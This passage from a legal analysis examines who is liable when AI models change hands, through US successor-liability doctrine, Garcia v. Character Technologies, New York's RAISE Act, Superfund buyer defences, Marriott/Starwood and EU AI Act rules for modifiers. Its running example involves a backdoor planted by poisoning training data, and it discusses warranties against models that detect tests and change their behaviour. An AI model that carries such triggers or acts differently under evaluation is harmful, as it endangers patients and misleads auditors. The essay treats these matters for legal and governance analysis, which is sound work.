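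A few other states follow California, with variations. The Court of Appeals of Washington (2025) explained that Washington's version requires the buyer to have taken substantially all the assets, leaving little more than a corporate shell, and to present itself to the public as a continuation of the seller. According to K&L Gates' *Recent Appellate Opinion Offers Litigants Reason to Revisit the Application Of Product Line Successor Liability in Asbestos Cases* (2025), the same court also limited the rule so that a company that took over a product line containing asbestos is liable only if its own version of the product contained asbestos too. In Pennsylvania, the rule is still controversial after more than forty years. Judge Bowes (2026), in *Dissenting Opinion*, refused to join a lead opinion that affirmed it.

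Most states reject both rules. New York does not accept the product-line exception, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Is 'Successor Jurisdiction' About To Become a Thing*. Ohio's Supreme Court refused to widen the mere continuation test because it wanted company sales to have predictable results and businesses to change hands freely, according to Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026). After Alaska's Supreme Court adopted continuity of enterprise, a member of the Alaska State Legislature (2003) sponsored a bill to reverse it, arguing that buyers would face unexpected debts and pay sellers less than a fair price. Opponents also fear that owners would break up a sound business and sell it in pieces, which would leave victims no better off.

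The complaint about lower prices is weak, because supporters want the seller's owners to pay through a lower price. The complaint about unexpected debts is much stronger, particularly for latent hazards. Opponents add that the buyer neither made the old product nor profited from selling it. This is true of a ladder the old company sold, but less true of an AI model, because the buyer often keeps earning money from the same weights that contain the fault.

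The Third Restatement follows the majority rule. Section 12 makes a buyer liable for the seller's defective products only under the four traditional exceptions. Section 13 adds a duty to warn, which applies even when none of those exceptions does. The duty arises if a reasonable company in the buyer's place would give a warning and the buyer either agrees to maintain or repair the seller's old products or has a similar relationship with the seller's customers from which it can profit. The test of reasonableness is the same as for a maker that discovers a danger after the sale, so the buyer must at least have had reason to know of the risk.

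Section 13's duty to warn suits AI companies well. A buyer that takes over support contracts for a model has the kind of relationship with customers that the section describes, and it knows whom to contact. The duty can apply even if the buyer did not cause the fault. But a duty to warn cannot help the first victim of a fault that nobody could have discovered.

### *Garcia* and the licence-and-hire deals

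Courts may not yet have ruled on successor liability for an AI developer. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known lawsuit to follow a licence-and-hire deal, did not test it, although the timing would have suited such a claim. The boy whose death led to the lawsuit died before Google made its deal with Character.AI, so any liability to his family already existed when Google hired the founders.

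In its 2025 order letting *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered whether Google had supplied a component of the app. Under Florida law, a supplier is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially helped build the part into the finished product and this made the product defective. The court found the allegations of the boy's mother, Megan Garcia, sufficient, including one that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. It added that Google would not count as a component supplier if Character.AI had merely used similar technology that Google had made public.

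The court also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it. To support the claim, Garcia relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of LaMDA, a chatbot model that Character.AI's founders had built while at Google. Google had refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Garcia filed a new complaint in July 2025 with more detail on this claim, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025).

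Garcia came close to arguing successor liability in one passage. She alleged that the founders had set up Character.AI to get around Google's safety rules and had then returned to Google in a deal that left behind "a shell of a company". But the court considered this allegation only when deciding whether it had jurisdiction over the two founders, who did not live in Florida, and it gave Garcia time to gather evidence on that point.

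The component theory could reach further than successor liability. One objection, raised on Eric Goldman's blog, is that it might make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for whatever others build with it, and that suppliers would then keep their models to themselves. In its order, the court decided only that the allegations, if true, would support a claim. After the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

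A successor claim against Google would probably have failed under the traditional exceptions. Character.AI kept its model, app and users. It also stayed in business for more than two years before its bankruptcy, whereas the *Campbell* court wanted the seller's business to stop at about the time of the sale. A claimant's best evidence would have been that the founders and several key employees moved to Google. The companies' own lawyers also told the court in April 2025 that only Google held a licence to the model, so the "non-exclusive" licence was exclusive in practice.

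Ownership might be easier to show in these deals than it first appears. *Campbell* distinguishes an ordinary job from an ownership stake, but Stradley Ronon warns that shares in the buyer increase the risk of liability even when the founder receives them under an employment contract. Large technology firms often pay senior engineers partly in shares. A founder who owned much of the start-up and now holds shares in the buyer looks rather like an owner who has kept an interest in the assets, although the buyer could argue that the shares are pay for future work.

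Microsoft's deal with Inflection would be a stronger test, because nearly all the staff left and the remaining company changed its line of business. A court could conclude that the old business had in substance moved to Microsoft. But Inflection still existed, kept its name and could be sued. Google's smaller deal with Contextual AI would be a weaker case unless the start-up soon stopped doing business.

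These deals expose a weakness in the doctrine. Under most of the tests, courts look for a transfer of property, but the weights can stay with the start-up while the large firm gets a right to use them and hires the people who know how to improve them. The start-up then keeps the old claims without the income it would need to pay them. Google's 2024 deal was worth $2.7 billion, while the winning bids in Character.AI's bankruptcy auction this autumn came to little more than $50 million. Heavy losses explain part of the difference, but a supporter of this view would still say that the large firm has taken the benefits of the business and ought to bear some of its liabilities. Judges have some room to agree, since Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has told them not to apply the merger factors mechanically.

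### New York's RAISE Act

Lawmakers could avoid these tests by stating in a statute who becomes responsible when a model changes hands. New York did so in the first version of its RAISE Act, a law on the most powerful AI models, and then took the rule out.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such training. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became "the large developer", even if it had never trained a model. The recipient had to maintain a safety protocol, report safety incidents within 72 hours and refrain from deploying the model if this created an unreasonable risk of mass harm.

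This clause concerned the buyer's own future conduct, so it would not have made the buyer liable for the seller's past breaches. It was also easy to avoid, because a seller that kept even a minor right to use the model would not have transferred full rights. A non-exclusive licence like Google's would never have triggered the clause. The bill as first introduced in the New York State Legislature in March 2025 would also have required courts to disregard the separate legal forms of related companies, and to hold them jointly and severally liable, if they had arranged their structure to avoid liability unreasonably and that structure would frustrate recovery. The legislature dropped that provision before passing the bill in June.

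Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that its broad duties were not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature had already agreed to bring it closer to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, reports that she signed the replacement on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

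The new text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no clause on recipients. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new state office before it deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and renew the statement whenever ownership of the model changes.

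A buyer that has never trained a model appears to fall outside this definition. This gap matters when an investment fund or an ordinary software company buys the weights alone. Many likely buyers train frontier models themselves and so already count as developers. A share purchase doesn't create the gap either, because the company that trained the model still exists, and the new parent's revenue may even push it over the $500 million threshold.

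Fine-tuning might bring such a buyer back under the Act. The computing power attributed to a model under the Act includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training. A regulator could therefore argue that a buyer which fine-tunes the purchased weights has trained a frontier model. The buyer would reply that the definition of a developer refers to computing power that "the person has used", and that the seller used almost all of it.

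The penalty clause is also unclear about buyers. The office can impose a fine of $1,000 a day on "any person" that deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement, and "any person" seems to include a buyer. But the clause refers to the statement that the section requires, and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. The Act also never defines a "large frontier model". The office could use its rulemaking power to clear this up. Unless it does, the state may learn that a model has a new owner but be unable to hold that owner to any safety duty.

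Neither version would compensate D, because both leave enforcement to the state and create no right for injured people to sue. The new Act also concerns disasters that kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

### Company B's liability to D

In the running example, A survived the sale and kept the purchase price. B did not agree to take on A's debts, A's owners received no shares in B, and there is no sign of fraud. B would almost certainly not inherit A's liability under the traditional exceptions. Even California's product-line rule would help D little while A can still pay, because the sale has not destroyed D's claim against A.

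D may not need any of these rules, because the nurse received the wrong dose a year after the sale, from a service that B was running for its own profit. D can therefore sue B for B's own conduct, but must still prove negligence or persuade the court that the model is a product.

Successor liability would matter far more if the nurse had received the same wrong dose a month before the sale and A had then dissolved. B had supplied nothing by then, so D could hold B liable only as A's successor. In New York, D would have to show that B was in substance the old company, and B's use of A's name and staff would help D do so. D would have a better chance under Washington's product-line rule, since B took nearly all of A's assets and presented itself as the same business. The limit from the asbestos case would not protect B, because B's copy of the model contains the same backdoor as A's.

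B could also argue in its defence that A had provided a service rather than a product. Hirschoff and colleagues cite a California decision that refused to extend the product-line rule to a service business's carelessness. A model that A installed at the clinic looks more like a product than one that A offered over the internet. The *Garcia* court treated Character.AI's app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. A wrong dose could be treated as either a defect or an expressed idea.

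If B discovers the backdoor after the purchase, section 13 would require it to warn the clinic about the product code, because B has a contract with the clinic. B would have this duty even if A alone were liable for the doses already given. If A had instead published the weights and company C had downloaded them, successor liability would not apply to C, because C bought no part of A's business.

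## The view that a buyer who investigated properly should be excused

The tests for successor liability don't consider how carefully the buyer investigated. Company B could spend months examining company A's model before buying the business and still inherit the same claims as a buyer that never looked. On another view, B should not have to pay for a hazard that someone else left in the model if B investigated properly before the purchase and acted responsibly afterwards. US law already gives buyers of polluted land a defence of this kind, though the analogy with AI models is closer in some respects than in others.

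### Why the owner of polluted land pays

The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA) of 1980, usually called Superfund, determines who pays to clean up land contaminated with hazardous substances. Section 107 of the Act (42 U.S.C. § 9607) makes four groups liable: the current owner and operator of a site, anyone who owned or operated it when the waste went into the ground, anyone who arranged for the waste to go there, and carriers who chose the site and took waste to it. The current owner is liable even if all the pollution predates its purchase. Liability is strict and usually joint and several, so a company that bought a disused factory last year may have to pay the entire cost of cleaning up arsenic from the 1920s. An indemnity from the seller does not stop the government from collecting from the owner.

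The original Act gave owners a defence if a third party alone had caused the pollution and the owner had no contractual relationship with that party. The Congressional Research Service's *"Innocent Landowners" and "Prospective Purchasers" Under the Superfund Act* explains that a deed of sale is a contract between buyer and seller, so even a buyer who knew nothing could not use the defence against pollution left by the seller. Congress extended the defence in 1986 to buyers who had no reason to know of the pollution, and added two further protections in 2002.

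### The three protections

An innocent landowner is a buyer who did not know, and had no reason to know, that the hazardous substance was on the land. *Third Party Defenses/Innocent Landowners*, a guide from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), also counts people who inherit polluted land and governments that acquire it involuntarily or by compulsory purchase as innocent landowners. A contiguous owner's land was polluted from a neighbour's property, for example through groundwater, and the owner must also have bought it without knowing about the pollution. A bona fide prospective purchaser can buy land knowing that it is polluted, if the purchase was after 11 January 2002 and all the dumping happened before the purchase.

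The three have much else in common, according to EPA's *Common Elements and Other Landowner Liability Guidance*. Each buyer must make "all appropriate inquiries" before the purchase. Afterwards, each must take reasonable steps to stop any continuing leak, prevent future ones and limit people's exposure to what has already escaped. Each must also cooperate with the clean-up and obey land-use restrictions. A contiguous owner or prospective purchaser must have no family, corporate or financial tie to a liable party beyond the sale itself, and must not be a reorganised version of a liable business. The buyer must prove that it meets every condition.

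Congress protected knowing purchasers because it believed that fear of liability was keeping investors away from old industrial sites. According to the Congressional Research Service, EPA had been willing since 1989 to agree not to sue some buyers in return for a substantial payment or help with the clean-up. Each agreement had to be negotiated, and by 2002 EPA had made only about 160 to 170. The 2002 exemption applies automatically to a buyer who meets the conditions.

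The buyer may have to pay the government if a government clean-up raises the land's value, because the government can then claim a "windfall lien" on the property. EPA's *Bona Fide Prospective Purchasers* limits the lien to the government's unrecovered costs or the rise in value, whichever is less. If the government has $3 million in unrecovered costs and the land's value rises by $1 million, the lien can be at most $1 million.

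### What the inquiry consists of

The federal regulation on inquiries, Part 312 of Title 40, is mostly about reconstructing a site's history. eCFR's *Innocent Landowners, Standards for Conducting All Appropriate Inquiries* requires an environmental professional to interview past and present owners and occupants, review historical sources and government records, and inspect the site and the neighbouring properties. A licensed engineer or geologist with three years of relevant experience qualifies, as does someone without a degree who has ten years of it. The professional writes and signs a report giving an opinion on whether there are signs of pollution.

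As its part of the inquiry, the buyer must consider anything it already knows about such sites and compare the price with what the land would be worth if clean, since a very low price can be a warning of contamination. The buyer must complete the inquiry within a year before the purchase, and the interviews, records review, inspection and signed declaration must be no more than 180 days old.

The inquiry only has to cover information that the buyer can get and review at reasonable cost, but the report must list any important "data gaps" and comment on how much they matter. The buyer may take soil samples to fill a gap, but the regulation does not require it. According to the Federal Register's *Standards and Practices for All Appropriate Inquiries* (2022), most buyers can follow E1527-21, a standard for "Phase I" site assessments from the standards body ASTM, though EPA does not require them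 to use it. ASTM states in the standard that no assessment can eliminate all uncertainty and that, beyond some point, more information costs more than it is worth. It adds that nobody should judge an old assessment by hindsight or by later techniques.

A Phase I environmental site assessment is a cheap way to obtain part of a valuable defence. The law firm Lippes Mathias' *Phase I Environmental Site Assessment* puts the average cost at about $2,500. That is less than 0.1% of the $2.7 million that a property company called Ashley paid for the land that led to one of the main cases on the defence.

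### How Ashley lost its protection

In 2003 Ashley bought about 27 acres of a former fertiliser works in Charleston, South Carolina, for a mixed-use development. It knew the soil contained arsenic and lead, mostly from slag that a manufacturer had spread on the site's roads before the 1930s, and it planned to clean the soil. In 2008 it bought three more acres from a company that had cleaned shipping containers there. That purchase followed "extensive pre-purchase environmental assessments", according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit in *PCS Nitrogen Inc. v. Ashley II of Charleston* (2013).

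Ashley had meanwhile sued PCS Nitrogen to recover its clean-up costs. PCS had never owned the site but was liable as the corporate successor of an earlier owner that had polluted it. PCS argued that Ashley should pay a share, and Ashley replied that it was a bona fide prospective purchaser. The trial court found that Ashley had failed several of the eight conditions for that status. The appeals court relied on only one of them, the duty of "appropriate care". Ashley had been slow to fill some old sumps, underground pits for wastewater that could leak, and its own expert admitted that it should have filled them a year earlier.

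Ashley objected that buyers would stop volunteering to redevelop polluted land if they could lose their protection over a minor mistake, even a harmless one. The court thought this argument went too far. An innocent landowner, who didn't know of the pollution when it bought the land, must still take due care, so a buyer who did know should have to take at least as much. Ashley had to meet all eight conditions for protection, so failing one was enough to lose it.

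Ashley lost the defence but had to pay only part of the costs. The trial court divided them by fairness, assigning 45% to the company that had spread the slag, 30% to PCS, 5% to Ashley and the rest to others, and the appeals court upheld the division. EPA also ordered eight parties, including Ashley, to carry out work that it estimated would cost $9 million. At 5%, Ashley's share would be $450,000.

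Two investors who had owned the land before Ashley bore a larger share of the liability, 16%. They bought it in 1985 without knowing of the pollution, learned of it in 1990, and went on grading and excavating. They had brought no arsenic or lead to the site, but moving polluted soil counts as a new disposal.

### The same inquiry for a model

Part 312 begins with the history of a site. The equivalent for a model is a record of which data sets it was trained on, where they came from and who has fine-tuned it since. *AI's Risks to M&A Deals Require Early Planning and Model Testing* (2026), written by three Quarles & Brady lawyers for Bloomberg Government, reports that buyers of AI companies increasingly require a "pedigree log" of every data set and every round of fine-tuning. Some also negotiate "technical walk rights", which let them abandon the deal if an audit cannot verify the model's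 history.

The lawyers worry mainly about copyright. *Bartz v. Anthropic* ended in a settlement of about $1.5 billion and the destruction of the pirated books, and they fear that a buyer in a similar case could lose the use of the model itself. A pedigree log is good evidence about copyright but weaker evidence about backdoors, because A's log would show that A had trained on pages from the open web but not that an outsider had written several hundred of them to plant a backdoor.

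For an AI model, the equivalent of government files on old spills is the developer's incident logs and safety test results. In its 2026 advice to buyers, Reed Smith recommends that the seller list every known oddity in the model's behaviour, every safety incident and the findings of its red-team exercises, in which testers attack the model as an adversary would. The buyer should also ask for the test logs and internal messages about the model's behaviour, to check that the list is complete. This is close to what Part 312 requires for land, and a seller can reasonably provide it.

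Reed Smith also recommends warranties, which are promises of fact in the sale contract that let the buyer claim money from the seller if they prove false. In one, the seller promises that its models contain no hidden mechanism, deliberate or accidental, that is likely to detect a test and change the model's behaviour in a way that undermines the result. In another, it promises that it has tested for backdoors and fixed or disclosed any it found. The second promise gives the buyer information, because the seller knows what tests it ran, but the first is closer to insurance, because an honest seller cannot know whether it is true. Katten therefore advises limiting any broad warranty that an AI system is accurate or reliable to named data sets, benchmarks and error margins.

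The analogy is weakest at the site visit. An environmental professional can learn a lot by walking round a factory, and many sites need no soil samples. Nobody learns much by looking at a file of weights, so a defence for buyers of models would have to require testing and give the buyer enough access to do it. Reed Smith suggests a right to run adversarial tests before the deal closes, under rules that protect the seller's secrets. How well the defence worked would depend heavily on how much such tests could find.

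The rules on expiry would have to be stricter too. Land changes slowly, but an AI seller may retrain its models, change the data sets or alter the safety guardrails between signing and closing, as Katten points out. A 180-day-old test report could describe a model that no longer exists. It would make more sense to tie the report to the exact weights file the buyer receives, which the buyer can verify with a simple digital fingerprint.

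Monitoring the model after closing is the counterpart of fencing off a polluted pit. Reed Smith recommends scheduled red-team exercises, repeats of earlier tests to see whether anything has changed, and a committee that approves models and handles incidents. It also suggests holding back part of the price for 18 to 24 months to cover AI claims. In the running example, the patient, D, was hurt a year after the sale, so B could still draw on this money. If a backdoor surfaced in the third year, the holdback period would already have ended.

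### What the defence would add

These contract terms already reward a careful buyer, but only in its dealings with the seller. A defence modelled on Superfund would also protect B from D's claim, so it is a much larger concession and needs a better justification.

This defence would also matter only where the law made B liable without fault, as under strict product liability or the AI LEAD Act's rule for anyone who "owns" a system, because reasonable care already defeats a negligence claim. A legislature that adopted such a broad rule for owners might want to add a defence for careful buyers, as Congress did six years after it passed Superfund.

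Some buyers would not qualify however well they had investigated. Under Superfund, a prospective purchaser does not qualify if it has a continuing corporate or financial relationship with the polluter. Under the same rule, the large firm in a licence-and-hire deal would probably have to argue that its licence was only the instrument of sale. The rule would also exclude a buyer that was the old company under a new name, which fits with the traditional exceptions in successor liability.

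The inquiry may also be too narrow. ASTM warns that its standard covers a particular piece of land and does not deal with purchases of whole businesses, which can bring liabilities for sites that the acquired business used to own. Similarly, an inquiry into one set of weights might reveal nothing about an earlier version of the model that A had sold to other clinics and that was still in use.

### Whether a buyer of a model can be innocent

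A buyer loses innocent-landowner status only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the substance behind the clean-up was on that particular site. Knowing that old factories often leak is not the same thing. Similarly, B knew that models in general misbehave, but it did not know of this backdoor. So although everyone who buys a large model knows that it probably has undiscovered faults, it doesn't follow that no buyer is innocent. The protection for knowing purchasers may still be the better pattern for AI, but this general knowledge is not enough to establish that.

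Treating B as a knowing purchaser also raises a practical difficulty. Ashley knew where the arsenic was and could plan to remove it, so it was fair to judge Ashley by how well it dealt with it. B cannot remove a backdoor it has not found, and can take only general precautions, such as having a pharmacist check unusual doses. The protection for knowing purchasers fits well when B does know about a danger, such as the model's ordinary tendency to make up answers, because a court can ask what B did about it.

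A better reason to prefer the protection for knowing purchasers is that it doesn't discourage buyers from investigating. If only innocent buyers are protected, a buyer who finds a fault before the purchase must walk away or give up the defence, so it does better to order the minimum inquiry and hope nothing turns up. A knowing purchaser can find the fault without losing protection, which depends on what it does next. Thorough investigation matters more for models than for land, because the minimum inquiry is less likely to uncover the problem.

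The drawback is that a buyer who knew of the risk can benefit twice. Suppose B gets $5 million off the price because it expects claims of that size, as in the earlier pricing example. If the law then excuses B from those claims, B keeps the $5 million. The windfall lien limits a similar gain for landowners, and a rule for models could do so by leaving B liable up to the amount of the discount. Courts would find this rule hard to apply when the price does not list the discount separately, but the sale documents will sometimes show it.

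In AI, a looser counterpart to the contiguous owner is a company that trains its own model on text produced by another company's faulty model. Its model may pick up the fault even though the company never acquired the weights, and the company would have even less chance than B of investigating the source.

### Marriott and Starwood

The nearest case from software involves a hotel company's guest database. In 2014 unknown attackers broke into the database of Starwood Hotels. Marriott bought Starwood in September 2016 without noticing the breach, which continued until Marriott detected it in September 2018, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Marriott penalty notice* (2020). The breach exposed personal information from about 339 million guest records, including unencrypted passport numbers.

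In July 2019 the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced that it intended to fine Marriott £99.2 million. At that stage it criticised the purchase itself, finding that Marriott had "failed to undertake sufficient due diligence" (the investigation a buyer makes before a deal), according to ITPro's *Marriott fined £99m for 2018 data breach*.

The ICO's final penalty, in October 2020, was £18.4 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ICO fine for data breach* (2020) explains that the decision concerned only Marriott's failures after 25 May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, and identified four main security weaknesses. The ICO therefore did not fine Marriott for what it had missed before the purchase, but it did not approve of the investigation either. The penalty notice gives no reason for the lower figure, so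 the reduction does not show what the ICO thought of Marriott's checks in 2016.

The ICO held that a buyer cannot treat due diligence as a "one-off" requirement. According to Clifford Chance's *Information Commissioner imposes second significantly reduced GDPR penalty* (2020), Marriott had a continuing duty to make sure that the systems it had acquired complied with the GDPR, and it could not defend itself by arguing that certain checks belonged to the period just after the acquisition. Marriott was liable for its own conduct, because it was fined for running an insecure system in 2018, although the intruder had arrived two years before the purchase.

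Marriott and Ashley were both faulted for what they did, or failed to do, as owners. That supports a rule based largely on the buyer's conduct after closing. But Marriott's case is a weaker guide to a fault like A's backdoor, because companies have well-established methods for monitoring their own servers for intruders. A buyer may have no comparable way to look for a hidden fault in a model's weights, and if no method is known, a regulator could hardly blame the buyer for not looking.

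### Objections to the defence

Critics can argue that buyers would treat the inquiry as a formality. Land buyers are free to ignore their consultants' recommendations, and a columnist in the New York Real Estate Journal has seen this happen many times over the decades, sometimes because the price seemed too good to pass up. The standards can also lag behind the hazards. According to SCS Engineers, an engineering consultancy, checking for new contaminants is optional in a Phase I assessment until federal law classifies them as hazardous. A standard for testing models would similarly cover the attacks its drafters knew about, and a model with a new kind of backdoor could pass every test.

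Superfund partly answers this by imposing duties that continue after the purchase. A buyer who files the report and does nothing more risks the same result as Ashley. Regulators can also decide that meeting a standard is not enough. Marriott had implemented the payment-card industry's security guidance, but Clifford Chance reports that this did not reduce its responsibility for all the other personal data it held. The rule on data gaps also helps, because a buyer whose report records that nobody screened the training data for planted text will have to explain that gap.

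These answers are convincing for hazards that show some sign after the sale. They are much less convincing for a backdoor that gives no sign until it injures its first victim, because the outcome then depends almost entirely on the buyer's inquiry before the purchase. Weil's reason for denying developers a best-practice defence would apply to buyers too.

The more serious objection is that excusing the buyer could leave victims without compensation. Under the U.S. Code, Superfund mainly covers the cost of clean-up, damage to natural resources and studies of health effects, and does not cover compensation for people who fall ill. When the law excuses a landowner, the cost falls on the government or the other liable parties, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit notes that a court dividing the bill can pass a bankrupt company's share to those that can still pay. If the law excused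 B and A had dissolved, D would bear the loss alone, and an injured patient is far less able to do that than the U.S. Treasury.

Supporters can reply that A is still liable, but that helps victims only if A still exists and has money. A better reply is to propose that the buyer pay something for its protection. Under EPA's old agreements, the buyer did this by contributing to the clean-up, and it knew its costs in advance. B could likewise pay into a compensation fund or buy insurance for the model's victims, and owe nothing more. Without such a condition, it is hard to justify giving a buyer the same defence against an injured person as against a government agency.

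### Company B's defence against D

Suppose B had hired a qualified tester before the purchase, interviewed A's engineers, obtained the training log and run its own tests on the exact weights it was buying. The tests would have found nothing, because none of them contained the product code. The report should have recorded that A had trained on the open web and could not show who wrote the pages. B would probably have met the standard for the inquiry, which does not require the inquiry to succeed.

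B's conduct after the sale is more doubtful. B kept the service running for a year with the weights unchanged. For a model that answers questions about medicines, a reasonable step would be to check each dose automatically against a standard drug reference. B could have done this without knowing about the backdoor, and the check would probably have caught a dose ten times too high. If B never added such a check, a court that followed the Ashley decision could well refuse to excuse B.

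The Superfund analogy also gives B only weak support against a claim for its own liability for this injury. The Congressional Research Service points out that Superfund excuses a prospective purchaser from liability as the site's owner or operator, but not from liability for generating or transporting hazardous waste. B is more like a buyer that sends old waste out to other people than one that leaves it in the ground, because it was supplying the model's answers to the clinic every day and earning money from them.

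It supports B much more strongly against inherited liability. If the nurse had received the wrong dose before the sale, B's careful inquiry would be a good reason not to make B pay for A's conduct. But if A had then dissolved, excusing B would leave D with nothing, so a condition that B carry insurance or contribute to a fund would matter most here.

In the other branch of the example, A published the weights and company C downloaded them. C could test them freely but might have no training log and nobody at A willing to answer questions, so its report would consist largely of data gaps. C also fine-tuned the model on hospital records before supplying it. The investors in Charleston became liable for other people's old pollution by digging in the contaminated soil. C could face a similar argument if its fine-tuning had made the backdoor easier to trigger.

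## The view that whoever modifies a model should take over its developer's duties

On another view, company C should be responsible for company A's model in A's place because C, unlike company B, changed the weights. European law has gone furthest in this direction, but it treats regulatory duties differently from compensation. A company owes regulatory duties, such as documenting its training data, to the public, and an official can fine it for neglecting them. It owes compensation to the person it injures, who can sue for it. Under EU rules, a modifier can take over some of the first developer's regulatory duties completely, but it usually becomes liable to victims alongside the developer.

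### Why the modifier

C was the last company to change the model. It chose the hospital records, knew that the clinic's staff would ask about doses, and could have checked its version's answers to a few thousand drug questions against a standard reference. A published a general-purpose model and may never have heard of the clinic. It could not have run that test, because C's version did not exist when A published the weights.

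Fine-tuning can also accidentally weaken safeguards that the original developer built well, even when the training data is harmless, so A's test results may not hold for C's version. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* points out that the original developer is unlikely to predict every risk that other people's changes create. If A had to answer for all of these risks, it would have good reason to forbid fine-tuning, and hospitals would lose specialised versions that A lacks the staff and medical knowledge to build.

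Latent hazards are the hardest case for this view, because C did not create the backdoor and may have no record of where A's training data came from. Many modifiers are also small. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 by early 2025, and many seem to be modified versions of older ones. Their makers range from individuals to multinationals, and a testing duty that a multinational could easily meet might stop an individual from modifying models at all.

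### Article 25 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for models. A system is the finished product, such as a recruitment tool with its screens and settings, and a model is the component inside it that produces the answers. The strictest rules for systems cover "high-risk" uses, including hiring, education, law enforcement and some medical devices. These rules apply mainly to the provider, normally the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site, the provider must have the system formally checked against the Act's requirements before marketing it, a process called a conformity assessment. Afterwards the provider must keep records and correct faults.

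The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the amended text, under which another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can then assign the duties differently. It also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

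A company can change a model's purpose without changing its weights. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that sends a job description and a batch of CVs to a general-purpose system and gets back a ranked shortlist. That company has become the provider of a high-risk recruitment tool, although it has not altered the model. Schnurr finds the case less clear when personnel staff rank the candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise the CVs. If that use also made the company a provider, many ordinary employers would have a provider's duties.

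Substantial modifications raise a different difficulty, because the Act measures a change against what the first provider foresaw in its conformity assessment. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs, then uses it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds video analysis. Together these changes are probably substantial. The case is less clear if the retailer only retrains the tool regularly on recent applications or lowers the cut-off score in the settings. The answer depends partly on how broadly the vendor wrote its assessment, so the vendor can influence in advance who bears the burden of later changes.

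Once another company becomes the provider, the first one stops being the provider of that particular system but must still cooperate. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 specify that, where relevant, the first provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. For latent hazards, this access could be more useful than the description of known problems, because a company cannot warn anyone about a backdoor it has not found.

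The first provider need not cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This exception is clumsily worded and, read literally, cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the first provider. But its closing words mention only cooperation and documents, so lawmakers probably meant to lift only those duties.

Draft guidance the Commission published in May 2026 gives companies another reason to write such an exclusion. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its documents present it as broadly applicable without ruling out high-risk uses. A developer that excludes medical use may therefore avoid the strict rules for high-risk systems, and a company that adapts the system for hospitals may have to meet them without the developer's help.

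The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Schnurr reports that in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibility passes between companies.

### One third of the original computation

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modifier significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or "systemic risk", meaning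 the large-scale risk that the Act associates with the most advanced models. The Commission treats using more than one third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change.

Developers measure computation in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Training a typical language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. Fine-tuning uses new data but leaves N the same. A modifier that retrains the whole model therefore reaches one third of the original computation only when its new data is about a third the size of the original data.

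Suppose A trained a model with 500 billion weights on about 17 trillion tokens, which takes about 5×10²⁵ operations. The modifier's threshold is a third of that, about 1.7×10²⁵, and C would have to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion tokens of hospital records to cross it. If C fine-tunes on 330 million tokens, it uses about 10²¹ operations, roughly 17,000 times fewer than the threshold.

If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3×10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3×10²²) for any other general-purpose model. The fixed threshold can work against the modifier. In the example, it would be a fifth of the proper level only because A had kept its compute figure secret.

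A modifier that exceeds the threshold must document its changes for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties cover only the modification and the new data. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the new version has it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission justifies this by arguing that the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such a large change would alter the risks.

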